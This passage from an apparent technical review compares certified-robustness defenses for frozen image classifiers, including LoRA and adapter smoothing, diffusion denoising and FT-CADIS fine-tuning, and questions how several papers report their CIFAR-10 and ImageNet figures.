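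DiffSmooth needs a classifier trained on noise, so it is not a defense for a frozen model, but it is the strongest denoiser-based system that Deng and colleagues compare with their adapters. On CIFAR-10, with the small classifier ResNet-110, plain diffusion denoising reached a certified accuracy of 45.8% at radius 0.5 and 25.0% at radius 1.0. DiffSmooth reached 62.8% and 41.2% with a classifier that had also been adversarially trained.

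### PEFTSmoothing

Fu and Wang start with ViT-B/16, pretrained on the large ImageNet-21k collection and fine-tuned for the task. They freeze it, add Gaussian noise to the training images and train only the inserted modules, using the ordinary classification loss. They try three kinds:

- LoRA of rank 2 on the query and value matrices, two of the weight matrices in each attention layer;
- bottleneck adapters after the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer;
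- 100 learned prompt tokens at the input of every layer.

They also fine-tune the whole model for comparison. Their baselines include the diffusion denoiser and two trained denoisers, the convolutional DnCNN and the U-shaped SUNet.

In a preliminary test, Fu and Wang compared prompt tuning with the denoiser DnCNN on noised images. At every noise level, both ViT-B and the larger ViT-L were more accurate with tuned prompts than ViT was with the denoiser in front of it. A prompt-tuned ResNet did worse than the prompt-tuned transformers. They conclude that large models can learn to classify noisy images directly, without a separate network to clean them.

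Their ImageNet results give that idea only partial support:

| Defense | Column "σ = 0.50" | Column "σ = 1.00" |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 61.1% | 39.0% |
| Prompt tokens | 38.7% | 16.0% |
| Adapters | 24.1% | 11.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 62.4% | 34.7% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 71.1% | 54.3% |

LoRA roughly matches full fine-tuning but trails the diffusion denoiser by 10 and 15 points. The adapters do much worse than LoRA even though they have more trainable weights. Since LoRA's result shows that a very small change can be enough, the adapters were probably poorly tuned, and their result is weak evidence about adapters in general.

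The columns measure different things in different rows. Fu and Wang label them by noise level, but the figures for the diffusion denoiser are certified accuracies at radii 0.5 and 1.0, which is how the paper by Carlini and colleagues lists them.

Fu and Wang give no radius for their entries, so for each σ they probably report accuracy at radius zero, where the vote only has to be correct. If so, the comparable figures for the diffusion denoiser are 77.1% and 60.0%, and LoRA trails by 16 and 21 points. If they instead set the radius equal to σ, the published gaps of 10 and 15 points are correct.

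Their clean accuracies can also be misread. For LoRA at σ = 0.50, they list 3.9% clean accuracy beside 61.1% certified accuracy. A smoothed system cannot certify more images than it classifies correctly, so the two figures must describe different systems. The 3.9% presumably comes from running the adapted model once on noise-free images, which it never saw during LoRA training. The smoothed system always adds noise, so this failure does not affect its votes.

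Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed when Fu and Wang made the inserted modules smaller, reducing the LoRA rank to 1 and the number of prompts to 10. They also found that one round of training on noised images from a new dataset worked about as well as adapting the model first to the dataset and then to noise.

### The black-box version

Fu and Wang designed another version for a customer who can only query the model. A frozen image encoder summarizes the picture, and a small trainable decoder turns the summary into a pattern of pixel values, which the customer adds to the picture. The design is a front end because the decoder works outside the model, although Fu and Wang call the pattern a prompt.

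The customer cannot compute gradients through the model and has to estimate them from its answers. The estimator, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, changes all the decoder's weights φ at once by small random amounts cΔ. It measures the loss L there and at the opposite point, and estimates the slope for weight i as

g_i ≈ [ L(φ + cΔ) − L(φ − cΔ) ] / (2cΔ_i)

Two evaluations of the loss give an estimate for every weight, however many there are. The estimate is very noisy, so training needs many repetitions.

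With a CLIP model on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, this version reached 83% certified accuracy, compared with 60% for DnCNN. Its certified accuracy was slightly lower than the diffusion denoiser's at small radii and higher beyond a radius of about 0.4.

However, the certificate does not follow from the published formula. If h(x) is the pattern and s its strength, the model receives

clip( x + s · h(x) ) + δ

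where δ is the smoothing noise. The noise comes after the pattern, so the theorem protects the picture with the pattern already added. An attacker changes the original picture x, which also changes h(x). Suppose a perturbation of length 0.1 alters the pattern so much that the combined picture moves by 0.3. A certified radius of 0.25 then gives no protection, although the attacker's change was much shorter than that.

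To get a radius for x, the defender would have to divide the certified radius by the largest factor by which this step can stretch a perturbation, and Fu and Wang give no bound on that factor. Denoised smoothing avoids the problem by adding the noise first, so that the denoiser and classifier together act on x + δ. If the code for the black-box version also adds the noise first, its certificates are valid.

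### Certifying adapters on ImageNet

CAF adds the adapter's output to the features that the frozen model computes just before its final layer:

F(x) = head( z(x) + a(x) )

Here z(x) stands for the frozen features, a(x) for the adapter's output and head for a linear layer that produces the class scores. For vision transformers, Deng and colleagues use low-rank updates of rank 4. For convolutional networks, they run the convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 alongside the frozen model. They train on noised images with the ordinary classification loss, as Fu and Wang do, but label their main results by radius. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent:

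| System | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAF, ViT-B | 71.8 | 53.6 | 45.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| CAF, ViT-L | 75.4 | 65.1 | 54.3 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| Diffusion denoiser, BEiT-large | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| DiffSmooth, BEiT-large | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |
| DMAE, ViT-L | 73.6 | 64.6 | 53.7 | 41.5 | 27.5 |

DMAE is a transformer that learned to reconstruct noisy, partly hidden images during pretraining. It has no separate denoiser when it classifies.

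CAF with ViT-L beats the plain diffusion denoiser at every radius, by 4 points at 0.5 and 11 at 1.0, and is within 2 points of DiffSmooth throughout. Deng and colleagues say they tested 500 ImageNet images, which would give a standard error of about 2 points. The differences between CAF and DiffSmooth could therefore be sampling error, but the 11-point lead over plain denoising is too large for that. The sample size is uncertain because 65.1% of 500 images would be 325.5, and they may have used more images for ViT-L.

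On ImageNet, LoRA trails the diffusion denoiser in one paper and leads it in the other, partly because the backbones differ in size. Moving from ViT-B to ViT-L raised CAF's accuracy by 3.6 points at radius 0.5 and 11.5 at 1.0. With ViT-B, the backbone Fu and Wang used, CAF matched the diffusion denoiser at these radii, even though the denoiser was paired with the much larger BEiT-large.

The labels explain much of the rest of the gap. In a separate test, CAF's ViT-B correctly classified 65.5% of noised ImageNet images at σ = 0.50 and 46.0% at σ = 1.00. If Fu and Wang's entries are accuracies at radius zero, the nearest equivalents are their 61.1% and 39.0%, which are only about 4 and 7 percentage points lower. Pretraining does not obviously explain this difference, because CAF had the higher accuracy even though Deng and colleagues used ImageNet-1k and Fu and Wang started from a model pretrained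 on the larger ImageNet-21k.

However, CAF's lead over denoising probably comes partly from its starting weights or training settings, not only from the adapters. BEiT-large, which is about as large as ViT-L, certified only 51.8% at radius 1.0 after Zhang and colleagues trained all its weights on noise. CAF certified 65.1% while training a small fraction as many weights, and a low-rank update has no advantage over full training that would explain such a difference. A fair test would put a denoiser in front of the same ViT-L that received the adapter.

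### Adapters at the wrong noise level

A defender who wants certificates at both small and large radii usually needs several noise levels. Deng and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each level on ViT-B and then tested every adapter at all three. The figures are percentages of noised ImageNet images that the model classified correctly:

| Training noise | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.50 | Tested at σ = 1.00 |
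|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 75.81 | 37.46 | 0.23 |
| σ = 0.50 | 55.65 | 65.45 | 0.21 |
| σ = 1.00 | 29.10 | 28.81 | 45.98 |
| One adapter, mixed levels | 55.31 | 55.14 | 16.29 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 73.32 | 62.82 | 41.67 |

The adapter trained for σ = 0.25 fell to 0.23% accuracy at σ = 1.00, little better than the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The adapter trained for σ = 1.00 did worse on lightly noised images than on the heavily noised ones it was trained on. A single adapter trained on all three noise levels did poorly at the highest.

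The ensemble runs all three adapters and sums their outputs with three copies of the frozen features:

F(x) = head( 3z(x) + a₁(x) + a₂(x) + a₃(x) )

Deng and colleagues then continue training the adapters and the final layer on noise at mixed levels. The ensemble averages 59.3% across the three tests, compared with 42.3% for the single adapter trained on mixed noise.

They recommend the ensemble for situations where the noise level is unknown. But in randomized smoothing the defender adds the noise, and so always knows σ. The defender could store the three adapters separately and load the one that matches σ, which would give 75.81%, 65.45% and 45.98%. This would beat the ensemble at every noise level and run one adapter per pass instead of three. The ensemble is therefore useful mainly where switching adapters is impractical. A full-range diffusion denoiser needs no switching, because one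 model covers all the noise levels.

Deng and colleagues found that ranks 3 and 4 worked better than rank 5 on ImageNet. Since a rank-5 update can represent anything a rank-4 update can, the difference must come from training. This finding and Fu and Wang's rank-1 result suggest that adapting a model to noisy images requires a much smaller change to the model than adversarial training does.

### Why the CIFAR-10 results are so high

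On CIFAR-10, Fu and Wang report 98.2%, 97.4%, 95.0% and 94.6% for LoRA in columns labelled 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. Deng and colleagues report 97.1%, 96.0%, 94.6% and 92.8% for CAF with ViT-B/16 at the same four values. Diffusion denoising with a ViT-B/16 classifier achieved certified accuracies of 76.7%, 63.0%, 45.3% and 32.1%.

The confusion between noise levels and radii accounts for some of the difference. The diffusion denoiser's accuracy at radius zero was 88.1% at σ = 0.25 and 77.0% at σ = 0.50. If those are the right figures to compare with LoRA's 98.2% and 97.4%, LoRA leads by 10 and 20 points, instead of the 22 and 34 calculated from the published columns. Those leads are still very large. However, Deng and colleagues label their results as radii rather than noise levels.

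A better explanation is that both teams may have added noise after enlarging the images. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, but the standard ViT-B/16 takes images 224 pixels wide, so the program has to enlarge them sevenfold at some point. Carlini and colleagues state that their CIFAR-10 results are for 32-pixel images, and their denoiser works at that size. Neither Fu and Wang nor Deng and colleagues state the size at which they add noise or link to code that would show it. The mistake would be easy to make, because if a program enlarges the images while loading them, the usual certification procedure then adds noise to the enlarged versions.

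Enlarging the image by a factor of seven in each direction turns one pixel into a block of 49. If an attacker changes one value in the small image by 0.1, 49 values in the large image change by 0.1, and the L2 length of the change is 0.1 × √49 = 0.7. A radius of 1.0 on the large image therefore protects only against changes of up to 1/7, or about 0.14, in the original. Smoother methods of enlarging give roughly the same factor in the worst case.

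The noise also becomes weaker. If the program adds independent noise of standard deviation σ to each of 49 copies of a pixel, the noise in their average has standard deviation σ/7. For a model that learns to average over each block, σ = 1.00 is therefore equivalent to about 0.14 on the original image.

The following table converts CAF's radii on the assumption that the noise came after the enlargement. The accuracies are the published ones:

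| System | Stated radius | Radius on the 32-pixel image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAF, ViT-B/16 | 0.25 | 0.04 (calculated) | 97.1% |
| CAF, ViT-B/16 | 0.50 | 0.07 (calculated) | 96.0% |
| CAF, ViT-B/16 | 0.75 | 0.11 (calculated) | 94.6% |
| CAF, ViT-B/16 | 1.00 | 0.14 (calculated) | 92.8% |
| Diffusion denoiser, ViT-B/16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 76.7% |
| Diffusion denoiser, ViT-B/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 63.0% |
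| Diffusion denoiser, ViT-B/16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 32.1% |

After the conversion, the two systems' results are consistent, because accuracy falls steadily as the radius grows. Training the classifier does not close the gap on the original scale either. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports certified accuracy of 80.3% at radius 0.25 and 39.9% at 1.0 for a ViT-B/16 trained behind the same 32-pixel denoiser.

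CAF's own results on noised images also suggest that its CIFAR-10 images were enlarged before the noise was added. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00, with the matching adapter each time, lowered accuracy by 30 points on ImageNet but by only 1.4 on CIFAR-10. The same noise should reduce accuracy more on small images, which have fewer pixels over which to average it out. It did so with the diffusion denoiser, where raising σ from 0.25 to 0.50 lowered accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on ImageNet.

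CAF's 92.8% also looks high next to results under attack. On a 32×32 colour image, an L2 radius of 1.0 covers every perturbation that changes each value by up to 4.6/255, so CAF's figure would be a guarantee against all of them. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey reaches 93.6% only on clean images and drops to 75.28% under attack at 8/255. CAF's figure is possible because the budgets differ, but it would be an extraordinary result for a low-rank update trained only on random noise.

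If the explanation is right, the certificates are still valid against attacks on the enlarged image, but they cannot be compared with certificates for the original CIFAR-10 images. The ImageNet results do not have this problem because those photos are already large.

The convolutional version of CAF has a separate anomaly. Deng and colleagues attached the ResNet-18 adapter to a ResNet-110 that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images. Certified accuracy rose from 42.8% to 73.2% at radius 0.5, from 23.0% to 62.0% at 1.0, and from 7.6% to 43.8% at 2.25. ResNet-110 normally takes 32-pixel images, so there is no obvious reason to enlarge them.

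Of the noise levels used, only σ = 1.00 can certify a radius of 2.25, and only when the model gives the correct class for at least 98.8% of the noisy copies of an image. CAF apparently met this condition on 43.8% of the test images. With the same frozen ResNet-110 and noise level, DiffSmooth classified at most 54.0% of images correctly even at radius zero, and certified 14.2% at 2.25. CAF's adapter is itself a classifier with more weights than the ResNet-110 it supports, so little of any real gain may come from the frozen features. Deng and colleagues do not explain why the improvement is so large at this noise level.

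Later work has developed both designs without repeating these experiments. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* addresses the mismatch between denoised and clean images. For adapters, Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar, in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, combine prompts with LoRA modules that they update at test time to make the model more confident on noisy inputs. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on several kinds of medical image. Rerunning either 2024 experiment with noise added at 32 pixels would be enough to test the CIFAR-10 explanation, but no such replication seems to have appeared by late 2026.

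## Adapting the classifier behind a denoiser

A defender who controls the classifier's weights can combine a denoiser with an internal update. The denoiser removes most of the noise, and the defender trains the classifier on the denoised images, which are slightly unnatural. On ImageNet, this gives higher certified accuracy than a denoiser with a frozen classifier, especially at large radii. But the classifier is no longer frozen, and tuning the denoiser instead can bring a similar gain.

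### The error left in a denoised image

The one-step diffusion denoiser estimates the noise ε in a noisy copy and subtracts its estimate ε̂. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, work out what is left. Putting the formula for the noisy image x_t into the formula for the denoised image x̂ gives

x̂ = x + √( (1 − α_t) / α_t ) · (ε − ε̂)

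The square root equals σ because of how the defender chooses t, so the denoised image is the clean image plus a scaled error:

x̂ = x + σ · (ε − ε̂)

If σ is 0.5 and the estimate for one pixel value is off by 0.1, that value is off by 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale.

Even an ideal denoiser makes such errors. Diffusion models learn by minimizing squared error, and the best prediction by that measure is the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy copy. Where the noise has wiped out a detail, those images differ and their average is blurry. Hedayatnia and colleagues noised and denoised 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the results were further from the originals as σ grew, both in pixel distance and in a learned measure of visual difference.

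A classifier trained on sharp photographs has seen few images as blurry as those from a one-step denoiser. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct answers do not. Carlini and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 classifiers show how much it can matter. On clean images, their Wide-ResNet had 95.2% accuracy and their vision transformer 97.9%. On images denoised in one step at σ = 1.0, accuracy fell to 35.8% and 50.8%, widening the gap from under 3 points to 15. With the 35-pass deterministic method, accuracy was 53.8% and 54.0%, so the Wide-ResNet's main problem was the blur in the one-step images rather than information missing from the noisy copies.

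The shift also affects tasks other than classification. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that denoising unattacked images at a high noise level lowered classification accuracy from 94.9% to 80.6%, the score for outlining objects from 79.3 to 61.3, and the score for retrieving matching pictures from 84.5 to 62.0. Denoising at a low noise level changed each by less than a point.

### When the denoised image shows another class

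Sometimes the denoiser's error is large enough to change what the picture shows. For example, a heavily noised cat may come out looking like a dog. Carlini and colleagues call this hallucination and suspect that it explains why their method loses its advantage at large radii. Training can teach a classifier to recognize a blurry cat, but it is unlikely to correct this kind of error, because a convincing picture of a dog contains little evidence of the original cat.

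Some of this loss is unavoidable because, as Jeong and Shin (2023) point out in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, a noisy copy contains less information about the class as σ rises, whatever the denoiser does with it. They also divided the errors of a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1.0 by how the votes fell. On 43.8% of the test images, the system was wrong and no class won a majority, while on another 7.6% a wrong class won one. They attribute the second kind of error to biases in the denoiser, which may associate a certain background with a certain animal. This division does not separate hallucination from covariate shift, because a denoiser that turns one cat into a dog, a deer and a frog on different draws also scatters the votes.

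Jang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning the classifier on hallucinated images does harm. If the trainer keeps the label "cat" on an image that now shows a dog, the loss falls only when the classifier classifies that dog as a cat. The classifier then has to either give less weight to the features that distinguish dogs from cats or memorize the image.

With unlimited data, the wrong labels should do only modest harm. Suppose we denoise 100 cats and 100 dogs, and 20 of the cats and all of the dogs look like dogs afterward. A dog-like image is then a dog in 100 of 120 cases, so a well-trained classifier still answers "dog", but with less confidence. Real training sets, however, are small enough for a large network to memorize, including the wrong labels, and training methods that push the network toward strong, consistent answers make those labels more damaging.

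### Plain fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to noise and denoise the training images, keep their labels, and continue training the classifier on them with the ordinary classification loss. Carlini and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at four L2 radii:

| Classifier behind the diffusion denoiser | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, frozen | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
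| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Vision transformer, frozen | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Fine-tuning gained the Wide-ResNet 6 to 10 points and the transformer about 3. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet matched or beat the frozen transformer, although it was trained only on CIFAR-10. Much of the transformer's original lead therefore came from its greater tolerance of denoised images.

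Hedayatnia and colleagues explain why training on single denoised copies helps a system that combines many of them. If p is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class for one copy, then

−log E[p] ≤ E[−log p]

The right-hand side is the average loss over copies, which fine-tuning reduces. The left-hand side is the loss of a classifier that averages its probabilities over all copies, so it cannot exceed the right-hand side. The certificate uses majority votes instead of averaged probabilities, so this justification is only approximate.

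In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) fine-tuned BEiT-large, which Carlini and colleagues had left frozen, on denoised images. A second smoothed network in their system chooses σ = 0.5 or σ = 1.0 for each image, and the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii. Fine-tuning raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 54.6% to 60.6% at radius 0.5, from 40.4% to 48.0% at 1.0, and from 28.0% to 33.6% at 1.5. At radius 2.0, it rose only from 15.6% to 17.0%, possibly because the network that chooses σ limits the certificate there.

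### FT-CADIS: leaving out the hallucinated images

Jang and colleagues developed FT-CADIS (fine-tuning with confidence-aware denoised image selection) to adapt the classifier without training it on hallucinated images. For each training image x with label y, they make M noisy copies and denoise each one in a single step. They then keep only the copies that the classifier F assigns to the correct class:

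S = { x̂_i : F(x̂_i) = y }

The rule is convenient but somewhat circular, because early in training the classifier also mislabels some blurry images that still show the right class, and it could learn the most about the shift from these. Jang and colleagues therefore reapply the rule at every training step, so that more images qualify as the classifier improves. If no copy qualifies, they keep the one with the highest score for the correct class. Repeating the selection matters most at high noise. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the average certified radius was 0.783 with repeated selection and 0.626 with a fixed one. The average covers all test images and counts misclassified ones as zero.

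The first of the two losses is ordinary cross-entropy on the selected copies:

L_select = (1/M) · Σ over x̂_i in S of CE( F(x̂_i), y )

The second is adversarial. It applies only to images for which all M copies qualify, since these are unlikely to produce hallucinations:

L_adv = 1[ |S| = M ] · max over i, ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ρ of KL( F(x̂_i + δ_i), ȳ )

The bracket equals 1 if all copies qualify and 0 otherwise. KL measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities, and ȳ is the average of the classifier's probabilities over the M copies. The trainer searches for the change δ_i to a denoised copy, with an L2 length of at most ρ, that moves the classifier's probabilities furthest from this average. On ImageNet, ρ is 0.25 and the search takes one gradient step. The total loss is L_select + λ · L_adv, where λ is between 1 and 4.

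Jang and colleagues tested each part by removing it. These results are for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0, and the last four columns give certified accuracy in percent:

| Training | Average radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 0.784 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 23.7 |
| No selection in the first loss | 0.726 | 52.4 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
| No mask in the second loss | 0.374 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
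| Cross-entropy on all denoised copies | 0.633 | 54.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 17.3 |

Training collapsed without the mask, the condition that all copies must qualify. Accuracy was about 10% at every radius, so the classifier was probably giving nearly every image the same class. A constant answer is correct for a tenth of CIFAR-10, and no attack can change it. With 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 1.0, the procedure can certify a radius of at most about 3.8. A constant classifier would reach that radius on a tenth of the images and score zero on the rest, for an average of about 0.38, close to the measured 0.374.

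The evidence that hallucinated images do harm is weaker in ordinary fine-tuning. Training on all copies gave the highest accuracy at radius zero, so the wrong labels did not reduce accuracy overall. Selection helped at radius 1.0 and above, where nearly all of the classifier's votes on an image must be correct. The adversarial loss also accounts for more of the improvement than selection does. Without selection, the masked adversarial loss raised the average radius from 0.633 to 0.726, and adding selection raised it to 0.784. FT-CADIS therefore trains the classifier to resist small changes to its input as well as correcting a covariate shift.

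### Less than a million trained parameters

For ImageNet, Jang and colleagues used ViT-B/16, with 87 million parameters, behind the 552-million-parameter diffusion model of Carlini and colleagues. They left the denoiser unchanged and trained only the classifier's final layer and rank-4 LoRA updates to the query and value matrices in every attention layer, a total of 0.9 million parameters. In a standard ViT-B, the LoRA matrices have 147,456 parameters and a final layer for 1,000 classes has 769,000, so LoRA accounts for only about a sixth of the trained parameters.

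| System | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BEiT-large (305M) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| ViT-B/16 (87M) with FT-CADIS | 71.9 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 39.4 |

The lead grows from less than a point at radius 0.5 to almost 10 points at 2.0, as expected if the problem gets worse with noise. However, the two rows use different classifiers, and results for frozen classifiers vary widely at radius 2.0. When Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with BEiT-large, they measured 24.0% instead of 29.5%. Jeong and Shin measured 12.6% with a frozen ViT-B/16 pretrained as part of CLIP. The benefit of adapting a given classifier could therefore be less than 10 points or considerably more.

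An experiment on CIFAR-10 avoids this problem by using the same small classifier, ResNet-110, with and without FT-CADIS. At σ = 0.5, FT-CADIS raised certified accuracy from 50.2% to 53.9% at radius 0.5 and from 30.9% to 38.3% at radius 1.0. At radius zero, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 68.8%. By contrast, plain fine-tuning improved Carlini and colleagues' classifiers at radius zero as well.

LoRA was almost as good as training the whole classifier. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.896 with a frozen classifier, 1.001 with LoRA and 1.013 with full fine-tuning, so LoRA achieved about 90% of the improvement. That share is approximate because the frozen classifier may be a different model. Jang and colleagues do not name it in this comparison, and elsewhere they list BEiT-large as the baseline. LoRA and full fine-tuning were compared on the same model, and the gap between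 them is much smaller than in adversarial training without a denoiser. One likely reason is that the denoiser has already removed most of the disturbance, which leaves the classifier less to learn.

### Training on the most damaging noise

Hedayatnia and colleagues also fine-tune the classifier on denoised images, but they first adjust the noise to make each image harder. They want to find noise that the denoiser misjudges in a way that misleads the classifier. For each training image, they

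1. draw Gaussian noise ε₀ and find the diffusion time t that matches σ;
2. add the noise, denoise the image in one step, and compute the classification loss;
3. calculate how the loss changes with each value of the noise, backpropagating through both the classifier and the denoiser;
4. move every noise value by a step η in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the total change if they have set a limit;
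5. repeat steps 2 to 4 as often as required, then add the final noise, denoise the image once more, and train the classifier on the result with its original label.

This method changes the noise before denoising instead of changing the denoised image as FT-CADIS does, so every training image is one the denoiser can produce. However, each search step requires a gradient through the denoiser, which has 552 million parameters for ImageNet.

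The method has no rule for excluding hallucinated images and depends on keeping the change small. Hedayatnia and colleagues take one step on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, η is 0.05 and the noise values have a standard deviation of 1, so the change is about 5% as long as the noise. Larger steps visibly distort the images. On MNIST, extra steps tended to improve certified accuracy at large radii and reduce it at small ones.

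For ImageNet, they placed the same diffusion denoiser in front of BEiT-v2, a classifier with 87 million parameters. The figures are certified accuracies in percent:

| Classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 23 | 13 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 32 | 22 |
| Fine-tuning on adjusted noise | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 | 29 |

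These results come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of up to 5 points. The 6-point lead of adjusted noise over plain fine-tuning at radius 0.5 is a difference of six images, and the lead at radius 2.0 is a difference of one. The advantage over the frozen classifier is more convincing, at 10 to 16 points throughout. The leads at different radii come from the same images, so they are not independent evidence.

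The CIFAR-10 test used 500 images and a ResNet-110. At radius 1.0, certified accuracy was 23.0% with the frozen classifier, 42.8% after plain fine-tuning and 46.6% with adjusted noise, so most of the gain came from plain fine-tuning. The 42.8% is surprisingly high, since Carlini and colleagues reached only 36.4% with the same method and a much larger Wide-ResNet. The difference suggests that training settings matter a great deal, and makes comparisons between papers unreliable. Hedayatnia and colleagues did not compare their method with FT-CADIS, but both reach about 40% at radius 2.0 on ImageNet.

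### How much of the gain comes from inside the classifier?

The ImageNet results with BEiT-v2 allow a rough estimate of how much the denoiser and the adaptation each contribute. If BEiT-v2 without a denoiser would score about 4% at radius 0.5, as the ordinary ResNet-50 does, the denoiser adds 58 points and adapting the classifier adds another 12, or about a sixth of the total gain. At radius 3.0, the denoiser alone reaches 13% and adaptation adds 16 points, more than half of the combined 29%.

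These shares depend on the order in which the defender adds the two parts. The low-rank updates of Deng and colleagues, on a ViT-B with no denoiser, reached 71.8% at radius 0.5 and 34.2% at 2.0. FT-CADIS reached 71.9% and 39.4% with a similar model behind a denoiser. By this comparison, adding the denoiser second gains 0.1 points at radius 0.5 and 5.2 points at 2.0. The comparison is rough because the two models had different pretraining and training losses, but it suggests that the gains from the two defenses largely overlap on ImageNet.

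On CIFAR-10, the denoiser seems to contribute more than adapting the classifier. In Jeong and Shin's comparison at σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, an ordinary ViT-B/16 behind a diffusion denoiser had a certified accuracy of 31.0%, while a ViT-B/16 trained on noised images and used without a denoiser had 24.4%. The 24.4% is also far below the 92.8% that Deng and colleagues reported for their updated ViT-B/16 at the same stated radius, which supports the suspicion that the noise Deng and colleagues used was effectively much weaker.

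Adapting the denoiser instead of the classifier can also improve results. Jeong and Shin fine-tuned the diffusion model while keeping the classifier fixed. One loss rewards the denoiser for images that the classifier assigns to the correct class with high probability, but leaves out confident mistakes. The other applies when two noisy copies of an image lead to the same wrong class, and pushes one prediction away from that class. This splits the vote, so the system can abstain instead of making a confident error.

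They then compared tuning the denoiser with the plain classifier fine-tuning of Carlini and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5:

| Part that they fine-tuned | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Certified accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.639 | 50.6% | 31.0% |
| Denoiser | 0.664 | 53.3% | 32.5% |
| Classifier | 0.664 | 52.7% | 32.4% |
| Both | 0.673 | 53.5% | 32.5% |

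Tuning the denoiser alone gave the same gain as tuning the classifier alone, and tuning both gave only a little more. The mismatch is between the denoiser's output and the classifier's expected input, so a defender can correct it by tuning either one. FT-CADIS probably gains more than this because of its adversarial loss, and nobody seems to have tested an equally strong loss on the denoiser.

### What the defender gives up

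Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a fine-tuned classifier is no longer strictly "off-the-shelf". The certificate remains valid, but the system loses several practical advantages of a frozen model.

To adapt the classifier, the defender needs access to its weights. Jang and colleagues note that FT-CADIS cannot be applied directly to public image services that keep their models private. Tuning the denoiser leaves the classifier unchanged but still requires gradients through it, so a customer who can only send queries cannot tune the denoiser directly either.

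The defender also needs labelled images for the task, which a ready-made diffusion denoiser does not require. FT-CADIS needs a separate update for each noise level. Sun and colleagues trained one classifier for two noise levels, so fine-tuning does not always have this restriction.

Finally, other tasks can no longer share a pass through the adapted backbone. LoRA at least makes the change reversible, because the owner can keep the original weights and load the update only for the robust service. Training only the final layer would leave the shared features unchanged. That layer contains most of the 0.9 million parameters that Jang and colleagues trained, so it is worth testing how much of the improvement it can provide alone.

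## Parameters, training cost and running cost

An "efficient" defense can be one that limits the parameters the defender trains, the parameters the defender stores, the computation for training, or the computation for each prediction. For example, a downloaded diffusion model needs no training by the defender, but it has to run on every input. A low-rank update needs training but can leave the computation for each prediction unchanged.

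### Trained and stored parameters

Fu and Wang give one parameter count for each defense they tested with ViT-B and describe all the counts as trained parameters. The table separates what the defender trains from what the defender has to store.

| Defense | Trained by the defender | Stored in addition to ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.081M | 0.081M |
| DnCNN denoiser | 0.558M | 0.558M |
| Prompt tokens | 0.929M | 0.929M |
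| Adapters | 3.39M | 3.39M |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.6M | 86.6M, if the original stays in use |
| SUNet denoiser | 99.7M | 99.7M |
| Diffusion denoiser | None, if downloaded | 52.5M |

The LoRA count of 81,418 parameters can be calculated from the layer sizes. A rank-2 update to one 768 × 768 matrix has 2 × 768 weights in A and 768 × 2 in B, or 3,072 in total. Fu and Wang update two matrices in each of 12 layers, which makes 24 × 3,072 = 73,728 parameters. The final layer for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 adds 7,690. The prompt count of 929,290 is 100 tokens × 768 values × 12 layers, plus the same final layer.

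Both counts therefore apply to a task with ten classes. A new final layer for ImageNet's thousand classes would be about ten times as large as the LoRA matrices. The rank-32 updates used in adversarial training are 64 times as large as these rank-2 updates, so a LoRA parameter count is hard to interpret without knowing the rank, which matrices are adapted and the number of classes.

Fu and Wang conclude that their three kinds of module have 1,000 times fewer trained parameters than diffusion denoisers and 10 times fewer than DnCNN. By their own counts, however, the diffusion model has about 650 times as many parameters as LoRA, 57 times as many as the prompts and 15 times as many as the adapters. DnCNN has seven times as many as LoRA but fewer than the prompts or the adapters.

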